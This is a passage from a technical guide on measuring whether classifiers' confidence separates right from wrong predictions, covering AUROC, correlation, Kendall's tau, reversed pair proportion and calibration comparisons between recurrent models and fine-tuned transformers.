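where a is accuracy and s is the standard deviation of confidence over all predictions. For the filter, this is 0.111 × 0.368 / 0.130 = 0.31. A value of 1 would mean that every right prediction had one confidence and every wrong prediction had a lower one. Zero means no linear relationship, and a negative value means that wrong predictions have higher confidence on average. If confidence is constant, s is zero and the correlation is undefined.

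### AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses this measure, with the same treatment of ties, to test whether a score can flag a classifier's failures.

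The filter's 838 right and 162 wrong predictions form 135,756 pairs. If every prediction has its bin's mean confidence, the right prediction has the higher confidence in 77,519 pairs and the lower confidence in 19,989. The other 38,248 pairs are ties, so

AUROC = (77,519 + 38,248 / 2) / 135,756 = 0.71.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a tester moves a threshold along the confidence scale and plots the share of right predictions above it against the share of wrong ones above it. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, 71% of the filter's right predictions and 32% of its wrong ones are above it.

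Testers should calculate AUROC from the original confidences rather than from bins. More than a quarter of the pairs in the example are ties, mostly in the top bin. Depending on the order of predictions within the bins, the true AUROC could be from 0.57 to 0.85. In the earlier example of a split top bin, where all 52 errors had a confidence close to 1, it would be 0.65. Rounding confidences to two decimal places before saving them loses the same kind of information.

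The precision of AUROC depends mainly on the number of cases with the rarer outcome, usually errors. With 162 errors, the filter's approximate 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.75. If a test of the same size had 20 errors, the interval would be about 0.60 to 0.82.

AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the predictions, so any strictly increasing change to the confidence scale leaves it the same. It therefore can't detect overconfidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence that language models state in words is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers usefully.

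Published AUROCs often measure something other than how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. For a spam filter, the usual AUROC is the chance that a spam message gets a higher spam probability than a genuine one. Roitman's second filter, whose confidence was 0.95 on every email, scores 0.71 on that measure but 0.5 for separating right from wrong predictions. Ulmer and colleagues use AUROC to test whether uncertainty distinguishes text that resembles the training data from text that doesn't.

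### Kendall's tau between uncertainty and loss

Correlation and AUROC treat every error as equally bad. Kendall's tau can also take into account how bad each one is. Ulmer and colleagues calculate it between a model's uncertainty and its loss, on the principle that a good model should be less certain about inputs on which it has a higher loss. The calculation compares every pair of predictions:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

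C is the number of pairs in which the more uncertain prediction also has the higher loss, D is the number in which it has the lower loss, and n is the number of predictions. Tau is 1 if the orders by uncertainty and by loss agree completely and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Different versions of tau treat ties differently, so a tester should name the version used.

Tau is most useful when outcomes are a matter of degree. Ulmer and colleagues' Finnish task was to label the part of speech of every word in a sentence. A sentence with one wrong label out of 20 is mostly right, so the researchers compared each sentence's loss with the average uncertainty over its words. They also calculated tau for single words, and the results varied widely between architectures.

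For a two-class filter scored with log loss, tau is misleading. Lower confidence always means higher loss among right predictions and lower loss among wrong ones, so every pair of right predictions raises tau and every pair of wrong ones reduces it. Because most predictions are right, tau would be about 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, even if confidence had no connection with correctness. At the filter's accuracy of 0.838, this baseline is 0.68. With an AUROC of 0.71 and no ties, tau would be 0.79, only 0.11 above the baseline.

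Log loss reveals problems that right-or-wrong scoring misses. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested how well models that detect shadows in overhead images transfer between places. It measured deterioration with a score that averages the error of the most confident predictions over all possible cut-offs. The deterioration was 0.136 when each pixel counted as right or wrong and 0.315 when each pixel contributed its log loss. The paper concludes that right-or-wrong scoring hides more than half of the calibration failure. The two scores have different units, so their ratio of 2.3 is only a rough guide, but right-or-wrong scoring does miss some failures. It depends only on the confidence ranking and the labels, so changes in confidence that leave both the same don't affect it.

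### Reversed pair proportion

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, proposed a measure that counts mistakes in the ranking directly. The reversed pair proportion is the number of pairs in which a right prediction has lower confidence than a wrong one, divided by n². Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, write it as

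RPP = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j 1[c_i < c_j, i is right, j is wrong],

where c is confidence and the bracket equals 1 when all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The filter has 19,989 reversed pairs, so its RPP is 19,989 / 1,000,000, or 2.0%.

This looks small because n² includes pairs of two right or two wrong predictions, which can never be reversed. In the filter's case, 13.6% of the n² pairs consist of a right prediction followed by a wrong one, and 14.7% of those are reversed. A classifier's accuracy, a, sets the maximum RPP at a(1 − a), although Xin and colleagues say that accuracy does not directly affect RPP. A filter with 95% accuracy and the same 14.7% of reversals would have an RPP of 0.7% because it would make fewer errors, even though its confidence would be no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

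RPP is therefore fairest for comparing different confidence scores on the same predictions. Xin and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. They compared ordinary softmax confidence with a method that runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and treats variation between the runs as uncertainty. Softmax confidence had an RPP of 3.7%, compared with 4.5% for the ten-run method. Accuracy was the same because only the confidence score had changed.

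Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report RPP and ECE for five pre-trained transformers. ELECTRA had the lowest RPP, but it also had the lowest error rate, which may explain part of its advantage. Dividing RPP by a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, removes this effect and, if there are no ties, gives 1 − AUROC.

### What distorts a correlation

Psychologists have studied the same measures for decades to learn whether people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that a correlation between confidence and correctness mixes this ability with the general tendency to report high or low confidence. Tests of classifiers have similar problems.

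If the office tested the filter only on messages with confidence above 0.8, the correlation would fall from 0.31 to 0.21 and AUROC from 0.71 to 0.63, although the filter would be the same. Both would fall because the test would leave out the messages whose low confidence was the clearest sign of a likely error. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Confidence can also have a narrow range because the classifier gives almost every input the same value. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found this in small language models whose stated confidence was usually at the top of the scale. Their AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, and this modest separation came from the 3% to 13% of responses with lower confidence. The paper argues that a deployed system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs.

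A rare warning can still be useful, even when AUROC is low. Suppose a filter with 162 errors gives 50 of 1,000 messages a lower confidence than the rest, and 40 of the 50 are errors. Its AUROC is only 0.62 because confidence doesn't distinguish the other 122 errors from right predictions, but checking those 50 messages is worthwhile.

When a system reports confidence only as "high" or "low", the correlation between confidence and correctness may be unable to reach 1. If a filter marked 5% of its predictions as low-confidence and all of them were wrong, the correlation would still be only 0.52, because 16.2% of all predictions are wrong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes a related problem in comparing yes-or-no confidence judgments from different models. Two models can agree completely about which questions are harder and still show a very low correlation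 if one outputs "yes" much more often.

The factor √(a(1 − a)) shrinks as the accuracy a approaches 0% or 100%. If the filter were 98% accurate but the confidences of its right and wrong predictions kept the same distributions, the correlation would fall from 0.31 to 0.13. AUROC would stay at 0.71, so it is better for comparing classifiers with different error rates.

In practice, AUROC often changes with accuracy too, because easier inputs change the distribution of confidence. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared easier and harder versions of two-choice tasks in three datasets from human volunteers. AUROC, the correlation and the difference in mean confidence were all substantially higher when the task was easier. AUROC rose by 2.3 standard deviations and the correlation by 1.3, so AUROC was less stable than the correlation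 in these datasets.

Rahnev also tested Fleming and Lau's view that AUROC, unlike a correlation, is not biased by generally high or low confidence. Recoding the volunteers' ratings upward raised AUROC by about 0.5 standard deviations and the correlation by 0.8, so AUROC was less affected than the correlation but still biased. This result may not apply fully to a classifier's continuous confidence, because people's ratings have only a few levels.

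**Pooling classes or tasks.** Suppose the office's topic classifier labels 500 messages "repairs" with a confidence of 0.95 and 500 "complaints" with a confidence of 0.75. It is right on 95% and 75% respectively, so it is perfectly calibrated. Pooling all 1,000 messages gives a correlation of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.70, similar to the spam filter's. But confidence is the same for every message within a topic, so it can't separate right predictions from wrong ones there. The pooled result only shows that "complaints" labels are less reliable, which the staff could learn from each topic's accuracy alone.

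**Uneven difficulty.** A test set that mixes very easy and very hard inputs usually produces a higher AUROC than one of uniform difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) checked how much this affected XCONF, which estimates a language model's confidence from experience. The study measured each question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, then compared right and wrong attempts only among questions of equal difficulty.

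XCONF still separated right predictions from wrong ones better than chance in 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, but its AUROC advantage over the confidence expressed in the models' written output fell from 0.08 to 0.05. More than a third of the original advantage therefore came from separating hard questions from easy ones. That is useful to a reviewer, but how useful depends on how much incoming messages vary in difficulty.

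### Near-constant confidence in the author-age study

Two studies from late 2026 show how these distortions affect real results. Both examine confidence stated in the replies of language or vision-language models, not a classifier's softmax confidence, so their figures don't predict how BERT or an LSTM would perform.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models typed copies of three short handwritten exam answers about happiness. The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Lee chose the answers because they contradict stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote casually about hockey tickets.

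The study analysed 3,225 responses under six conditions, including one in which the models were told that the answers came from a college exam. The correlations below pool the four conditions in which models matched answers to writers and gave a single confidence for each match. The accuracies come from the condition without context, where random matching would score 33%.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Mean confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Correlation with correctness |
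|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 |

DeepSeek V4 had the narrowest spread of confidence and almost no correlation between confidence and correctness. Lee's figures imply that its confidence was only about 0.2 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-4o's confidence was about 4.6 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so sending its low-confidence answers to a reviewer would have been worse than choosing answers at random.

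Nearly constant confidence can still correlate strongly with correctness, because correlation does not depend on scale. A model that always stated 88 when right and 87 when wrong would have a correlation of 1. Lee argues otherwise, but this holds only if the remaining variation is mostly noise. A narrow range also does not explain all the results. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest spread and no detectable correlation, while Gemini's spread was almost as narrow as DeepSeek's and its correlation was negative.

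Lee calls the work a case study, and three texts are too few to show how these models behave in general. If a model was most confident about one text and usually misjudged it, that text alone could make the correlation negative. The rows are also dependent, since a model that matches two answers correctly must get the third right. Lee tests the correlations without accounting for this, so the evidence for the weaker correlations, such as Claude's and Gemini's, is less certain than it appears.

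### Differences between answers in the brain MRI study

In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models on 3,888 single slices from brain scans. For each slice, the models generated an answer on whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, with a stated confidence. Patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, provided 1,206 slices, 70% of which contained a marked abnormality. The other 2,682 came from healthy volunteers, and the researchers counted them all as negative.

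The researchers wanted to know where any relationship between confidence and correctness came from. They split the covariance, which is the correlation before division by the two standard deviations, into two parts:

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) × (μ_yes − μ_no) × (A_yes − A_no) + [q × Cov_yes(c, z) + (1 − q) × Cov_no(c, z)].

Here c is confidence, z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the share of "yes" answers. For "yes" and "no" separately, μ is mean confidence and A is accuracy. The part before the square brackets compares "yes" with "no", and is positive if the answer with higher mean confidence is also more accurate. The part in brackets measures whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones within "yes" and within "no".

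The same calculation works for the topic classifier. Half its labels are "repairs", and both confidence and accuracy are 0.20 higher for these than for "complaints". The covariance is 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.01, all of it from the difference between labels. If a change in the office's messages swapped the two accuracies, the covariance would become −0.01, even though confidence stayed the same.

The scans gave a similar result. Gemma-4-12B, one of the eight models, had a mean confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. Its "no" answers had a mean confidence of 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right, so the model's higher confidence in "yes" gave a correlation of −0.82 between confidence and correctness. Among patients, "yes" was the more reliable answer and the correlation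 was positive. The correlation changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, though some of the correlations were close to zero.

The two groups also differed in their scanners and in how the images were prepared, so Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices to vary only how common abnormalities were. When the share of slices with an abnormality fell from 70% to 10%, the share of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%.

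They then tested whether confidence could decide which answers to accept and which to defer to a clinician. For each model, they tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices and recorded the largest share of slices that it could accept while keeping errors within a limit. They compared this with a rule that ignored confidence and accepted all "yes" answers, all "no" answers or everything. These are the results for four of the models:

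| Model | Threshold, at most 10% errors | Threshold, at most 20% errors | Answer-only rule, at most 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 57.8% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 35.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

No threshold met a 5% limit for any of the eight models. This is strong negative evidence, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right, which favours the models. The positive figures are optimistic for the same reason.

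For Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B, accepting every "yes" covered more slices than selecting answers by confidence. MedGemma-4B appears to have been more confident in its "no" answers than in its "yes" answers, although only 38% of its "no" answers were right, so a high threshold favoured its worse answers. Confidence was more useful for Qwen3.6-27B. Its "yes" answers taken together narrowly missed the 20% limit, but applying a confidence threshold left a large group that met it.

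The reference labels came from outlines of abnormal tissue, not from a radiologist's reading of each slice, so some apparent errors may have been reasonable answers. The researchers repeated the test for four models using only large abnormalities and negative slices far from any marked tissue. Again, no threshold met the 5% limit. Results at the looser limits depended more on the choice of slices. For example, GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at the 20% limit rose from 2.5% to 56%. The split of the covariance is less certain than the threshold results, because the researchers had the necessary averages for only four models, and some of those averages combined both groups.

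### Which measures to report together

Users need measures of both separation and calibration, but studies often report only one. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of how well they distinguished outcomes, but only 36% with a measure of calibration. ECE alone doesn't measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, and some corrections reduce ECE while removing that separation.

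For a classifier whose predictions are simply right or wrong, a sensible minimum is:

- accuracy and the number of errors;
- ECE, with the binning rule;
- AUROC for right against wrong predictions, with an interval;
- mean confidence on right and on wrong predictions.

The tester should then recalculate AUROC separately for each predicted label and each important source of messages. If these values are close to 0.5, confidence adds little information beyond the label or source.

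Reporting the correlation between confidence and correctness is optional, but it should be accompanied by the standard deviation of confidence. Kendall's tau is useful when some errors are more severe than others, and the reversed pair proportion is useful for comparing several confidence scores on the same predictions. None of these measures shows how many errors have confidence above the level at which the system acts without review, so the tester should count those separately.

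## Comparing recurrent models with fine-tuned transformers

Fine-tuned transformers usually classify text more accurately than recurrent models, but the evidence that they are better calibrated is mixed. On text that resembles their training data, both can have small calibration errors, and the recurrent model's error is sometimes smaller. On unfamiliar text, transformers are usually better calibrated, largely because they misclassify less of it. The results for recurrent models described below date from 2017 to 2022, and the models in these studies differ in much more than architecture.

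### A recurrent classifier before BERT

Guo and colleagues measured the calibration of a recurrent text classifier in 2017, the year before BERT appeared. They used a TreeLSTM, a variant of the LSTM that follows a sentence's grammatical structure. It combines word states into phrase states, and phrase states into one state for the whole sentence.

On film reviews, the TreeLSTM had an ECE of 6.63% when classifying sentiment as positive or negative (1,821 test sentences) and 6.71% when classifying it into five grades (2,210 test sentences). Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 1% to 3% on test sets of this size, so the TreeLSTM was clearly miscalibrated.

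The same study included two deep averaging networks, which average the embeddings of all the words in a text and ignore their order. One sorted news articles into 20 categories and had an ECE of 8.02%. The other sorted Reuters articles into eight categories and had an ECE of 0.85%, but it was wrong on only about 3% of them, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is not specific to one architecture. They tested each type of network on different tasks, so we can't use their results to rank the types by calibration.

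### BERT and RoBERTa against two older networks

Desai and Durrett made a more direct comparison in 2020. They trained four networks on each of three tasks, then tested them on held-out examples from the same dataset and on a related dataset that the networks had not seen:

- In natural language inference, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data, SNLI, came from image captions, and the shifted test set, MNLI, covers several genres.
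- In paraphrase detection, the network decides whether two texts mean the same. It learned from pairs of questions on the website Quora (QQP) and then faced pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- In commonsense reasoning, the network chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. It learned from SWAG and then faced HellaSWAG, a harder dataset designed to exploit the biases of pre-trained models.

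The table shows ECE in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. Desai and Durrett used ten bins and averaged each result over five training runs.

| Test set | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.02 (84.6%) | 1.33 (88.3%) | 2.54 (90.0%) | 1.93 (91.2%) |
| MNLI, shifted | 8.79 (57.1%) | 12.78 (60.9%) | 7.03 (73.5%) | 3.62 (78.8%) |
| QQP | 3.37 (85.9%) | 3.65 (87.8%) | 2.71 (90.3%) | 2.33 (91.1%) |
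| TwitterPPDB, shifted | 9.79 (83.4%) | 8.38 (84.0%) | 8.51 (87.6%) | 9.55 (86.7%) |
| SWAG | 5.98 (46.8%) | 7.01 (52.1%) | 2.49 (79.4%) | 1.76 (82.5%) |
| HellaSWAG, shifted | 40.37 (32.5%) | 19.57 (32.1%) | 12.62 (34.5%) | 11.93 (41.7%) |

Of the two older networks, only ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) is clearly recurrent. It reads each sentence with LSTMs in both directions and uses attention to compare the two sentences. The original Decomposable Attention design, which Parikh and colleagues published in 2016, appears to have no recurrent layer, although Desai and Durrett also list it as an LSTM. It uses attention to match words in one sentence with words in the other, and small feed-forward networks, which carry no state from word to word, for the remaining steps.

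The reported model size supports this reading. With 300-dimensional embeddings, 200-unit layers and three output labels, the non-recurrent design has 381,803 trainable parameters, and Desai and Durrett report 382,000. A single 200-unit LSTM layer with the same embeddings as input would need about 401,000 on its own. The lowest error on SNLI therefore probably comes from a non-recurrent network, and ESIM is better evidence of how recurrent models behave.

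On familiar text, ESIM had a lower calibration error than both transformers on SNLI and a higher one on QQP and SWAG. The SNLI difference is small, at 0.6 points from RoBERTa and 1.2 from BERT. With about 4,900 sentence pairs in the SNLI test set, even a perfectly calibrated model with a similar spread of confidence would have a measured error of roughly 0.7 points because of sampling noise. Desai and Durrett don't report how much the results varied across the five runs. On SWAG, the transformers' calibration error was about five points lower than ESIM's, a more substantial difference, but they answered about 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 52% for ESIM.

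The transformers' advantage was larger on two of the three shifted test sets. On MNLI, ESIM's calibration error was 3.5 times RoBERTa's. But on TwitterPPDB, ESIM had the lowest calibration error of the four networks, and all four were within 1.5 points of one another. TwitterPPDB labels two tweets as paraphrases if they link to the same web address, so some predictions counted as wrong may be correct. Such labeling mistakes would worsen every network's measured calibration.

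These figures give a rough idea of why the transformers did better. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, ESIM's mean confidence fell 16 points, from about 90% on SNLI to 74% on MNLI, and RoBERTa's fell 11 points, from 93% to 82%. But ESIM's accuracy fell 27 points and RoBERTa's only 12, so ESIM had the larger gap between confidence and accuracy on MNLI.

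Results on HellaSWAG are similar. RoBERTa's mean confidence would be about 54%, compared with about 52% for ESIM, so its lower calibration error came from its accuracy, which was almost ten points higher. BERT was only about two points more accurate than ESIM, so its lower calibration error came more from its lower confidence, which averaged about 47%.

### LSTMs and BERT variants in three languages

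Ulmer and colleagues compared more recurrent models in 2022, on tasks with far less training data. The tasks were sorting English voice commands by what the user wanted, finding names in Danish news text, and labelling parts of speech in Finnish. They also tested the models on data unlike their training data, including 109 Danish tweets and 2,122 Finnish texts from hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry. The English commands in this second test fitted none of the available categories, so no prediction on them could be right.

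The recurrent models included a plain LSTM, an ensemble that averages the probabilities of several LSTMs, and three other variants. None of the transformers was a plain fine-tuned BERT. Variational BERT switches off random parts of the network during prediction and averages several runs. DDU BERT adds a model of how typical a text is of the training data. SNGP BERT replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method meant to be less certain far from its training examples.

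#### Problems with the calibration figures

The study's ECE figures hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. On Danish, a model with 22% accuracy has an ECE of 17.19, and one with 95% accuracy has 16.37. On English, DDU BERT has 79% accuracy and an ECE of 77.02, which is impossible for the ordinary measure. On average, it takes only 1.46 labels to cover 95% of the model's probability, so at least 54% of the commands must have a single label with a confidence of 0.95 or more. With that pattern and 79% accuracy, ECE could not exceed about 67.

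Ulmer and colleagues also report an adaptive calibration error, which varies more between models, but they can't have computed it with the per-class formula that Nixon and colleagues proposed. That formula divides by the number of classes, K, and its result can't exceed 2/K, because the probabilities and the true label frequencies each add up to 1 across the classes. The English task has at least 144 classes, so the limit is at most 0.014, but the reported values reach 0.49. These values are best used to rank models roughly within one language, not to measure gaps in percentage points.

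On English, the adaptive error was 0.49 for the plain LSTM, 0.09 for the LSTM ensemble and 0.00 for DDU BERT, although their accuracies were all between 79% and 81%. The ensemble is the safer comparison with BERT, because the plain LSTM's output is suspicious. It took 144 labels on average to cover 95% of the plain LSTM's probability, so the model spread its probability almost evenly over all the classes. The ensemble needed only 4.27 labels. Averaging nearly even distributions gives another nearly even distribution, so either the ensemble's members differed from the plain LSTM or the researchers processed their probabilities differently.

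#### Whether uncertainty follows loss

Kendall's tau compares only how predictions rank by uncertainty and by loss, so an overall flattening of the probabilities affects it less. Ulmer (2024) includes the same experiments in the thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* and treats a positive tau as the desired result. Both texts contain a sentence that explains negative values as higher uncertainty going with higher loss, but by their own definition, a negative tau means that the model was more certain when its loss was higher.

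The table gives results on familiar text followed by results on shifted text. Tau here compares individual words or word parts.

| Language and model | Accuracy | Adaptive error | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, LSTM | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.16 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.47 |
| Danish, LSTM ensemble | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.44 → 0.45 |
| Danish, Variational BERT | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.42 → 0.17 |
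| Danish, DDU BERT | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.25 |
| Finnish, LSTM | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| Finnish, LSTM ensemble | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| Finnish, Variational BERT | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
| Finnish, DDU BERT | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.26 |

On Danish, DDU BERT had the highest tau of these models on news text, but its tau was 0.31 lower on tweets, a loss of more than half. The plain LSTM's tau hardly changed. Lower accuracy does not explain the drop. If tau's baseline is about 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, DDU BERT's three-point loss of accuracy would lower that baseline by only 0.06.

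Ulmer and colleagues conclude that LSTM-based models give more reliable uncertainty estimates on shifted text, but the Finnish results only partly support this. Tau fell by about a third for both the plain LSTM and DDU BERT, and DDU BERT's remained higher. The Danish result is based on only 109 tweets, and most words in them are not names. A Bayesian LSTM in the same study had 93% accuracy on Danish news but scored only 0.07 on macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally. It probably labelled nearly every word as "not a name".

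The taus have two further weaknesses. The researchers calculated several uncertainty measures for each model and reported whichever gave the best tau, which favours models with more measures. The Danish taus are also lower than expected. The baseline would be about 0.84 at 92% accuracy, so ties between predictions or some other detail of the calculation probably lowered them.

A separate test measured whether uncertainty was higher on shifted text than on familiar text. On Danish, the BERT variants had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the recurrent models. Variational and DDU BERT were better at detecting that the tweets were unfamiliar, but their uncertainty was less useful for identifying which words they had labelled wrongly. The BERT variants did not have this advantage on English or Finnish, where the LSTM ensemble had the highest AUROC (0.92 and 0.67, respectively).

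The English task is the most relevant to someone building a message filter, because each text receives a single label. On this task, DDU BERT and the plain LSTM were both 79% accurate, but DDU BERT had a higher tau (0.87 compared with 0.75). This is some evidence that a fine-tuned transformer can rank its predictions better even when it is no more accurate, though only on familiar text.

When Ulmer and colleagues ranked whole Danish sentences by their average uncertainty, tau was negative for both families. For the plain LSTM, it was −0.26 on news text and −0.28 on tweets. For DDU BERT, it was −0.24 on news text and −0.38 on tweets. Choosing sentences for review by either model's average uncertainty would therefore have been worse than choosing them at random. Ulmer suggests that a few extreme scores for single words distorted the averages.

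### Differences among transformers

Pre-trained transformers also differ from one another in calibration. Xiao and colleagues tested five pre-trained encoders, each in a base version of 109 to 140 million parameters and a large version of 335 to 350 million. They evaluated the models on sentiment analysis, natural language inference and commonsense reasoning, using an in-domain and a shifted test set for each task. They tuned the learning rate for every combination of model and dataset and trained each combination six times.

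The five encoders differ mainly in how they learned from general text:

| Encoder | Pre-training text | Pre-training task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | Predict hidden words and judge whether one passage follows another |
| RoBERTa | 161 GB | Predict hidden words, with a changing choice of which to hide |
| DeBERTa | 85 GB | The same as RoBERTa, with a modified attention mechanism |
| XLNet | 161 GB | Predict words in varying orders |
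| ELECTRA | 161 GB | Detect which words another model has replaced |

On familiar text, BERT had a higher calibration error than the other four encoders on all three tasks. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more pre-training text improves calibration. Their results fit this explanation, but the encoders trained on more text also had different pre-training tasks. The amount of text can't be the only factor, because XLNet, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were all pre-trained on 161 GB and behaved differently.

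All five encoders were worse calibrated on shifted text, and XLNet deteriorated most. ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest calibration error throughout. It was also the most accurate, so it may be better calibrated partly because it made fewer errors. Xiao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ELECTRA is better calibrated because it learns from every word in a text and its training texts contain none of the artificial masks that BERT's do.

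Large versions were slightly worse calibrated than base versions on familiar sentiment and inference data, but better calibrated on shifted data. On commonsense reasoning, they were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data. Models that were better calibrated on shifted text also tended to be more accurate on it, which fits Desai and Durrett's figures for ESIM and RoBERTa.

In both studies, RoBERTa is better calibrated than BERT on familiar text. This comparison is the closest either study comes to isolating the effect of pre-training, because the two models have almost the same architecture. In Desai and Durrett's tests, RoBERTa's ECE was 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than BERT's on all three familiar test sets. The differences are modest, but better pre-training reduced calibration error without a change from recurrence to attention.

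### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies of fine-tuned encoders mostly compare them with larger language models, not with recurrent networks. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders on ten social-media datasets in five languages. The encoders labelled each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Both were versions of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and had already been trained to recognise emotions. The first, from the company tabularisai, was trained on synthetic text, and the second, XLM-EMO, on real posts.

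The researchers fine-tuned each encoder separately on each dataset, with three random seeds, and tested it on all the datasets. They calculated ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

| Model | ECE, tested on its own dataset | ECE, tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| tabularisai encoder | 0.129 | 0.226 |
| XLM-EMO | 0.134 | 0.195 |

The calibration errors on familiar text are about five times as large as those in Desai and Durrett's tests of BERT and RoBERTa. Small test sets explain only part of this difference. The smallest had 163 texts, but a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured error of only very roughly 0.03 across all ten. Limited training data is a more likely reason, since nine of the ten training sets had fewer than 4,300 texts. Training for up to 20 passes may also have contributed, as may the greater difficulty of labelling emotions consistently compared with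 paraphrases. The study did not vary these factors separately. The extra weight that training gave to rare emotions was not the cause, because removing its effect left calibration unchanged.

Both models again became less accurate as well as less calibrated on other datasets. The tabularisai encoder's macro-F1 fell by 16.3 points and its ECE rose by 0.097, while XLM-EMO's macro-F1 fell by 9.5 points and its ECE rose by 0.061. The comparison is imperfect because the XLM-EMO averages leave out two of the ten datasets, which it had already been trained on.

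Three decision models that were not trained on these datasets had lower ECEs, from 0.088 to 0.098. They were better calibrated than the fine-tuned encoders even on the encoders' own datasets, but rescaling each model's confidence with labelled texts from the target dataset removed that difference. A fine-tuned transformer is therefore not necessarily the best-calibrated option for a new task, even with labelled examples.

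One pair of models in this study shows that later training can change calibration even when the architecture stays the same. Strands Decider 2B and Qwen3.5-2B started from the same pre-trained network. Strands then learned to choose among fixed options, partly by imitating a larger model, while Qwen learned to follow instructions. Strands had an ECE of 0.088, and Qwen had 0.104 when the researchers derived its confidence from the probabilities of the four labels. Strands also scored almost ten points higher on macro-F1.

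The direction of miscalibration also varies among transformers. Stekel's encoders were overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but Stekel cites an independent test in which Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder, was underconfident.

None of the comparisons described here includes a newer recurrent design such as xLSTM, Mamba or RWKV. Like an LSTM, these networks carry a state forward through a text, but developers have pre-trained them on large amounts of general text, as they do with transformers. Results for an LSTM with no pre-training may therefore not apply to them.

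### What else differs between the two families

Pre-training, rather than architecture, is the most obvious alternative explanation for the transformers' results. In the studies by Desai and Durrett and by Ulmer and colleagues, only transformers were fully pre-trained, so no analysis of the results can separate the effect of pre-training from that of architecture.

Higher accuracy can also lower ECE without any improvement in how a model sets its confidence. Suppose the housing office replaces its spam filter with one that gives the same confidences but corrects 40 of the 162 errors. Accuracy rises from 83.8% to 87.8%, while mean confidence stays at 89.65%, so the difference between them falls from about 5.9 points to 1.9. The office would benefit from the change, but the new filter would be no more cautious about difficult messages.

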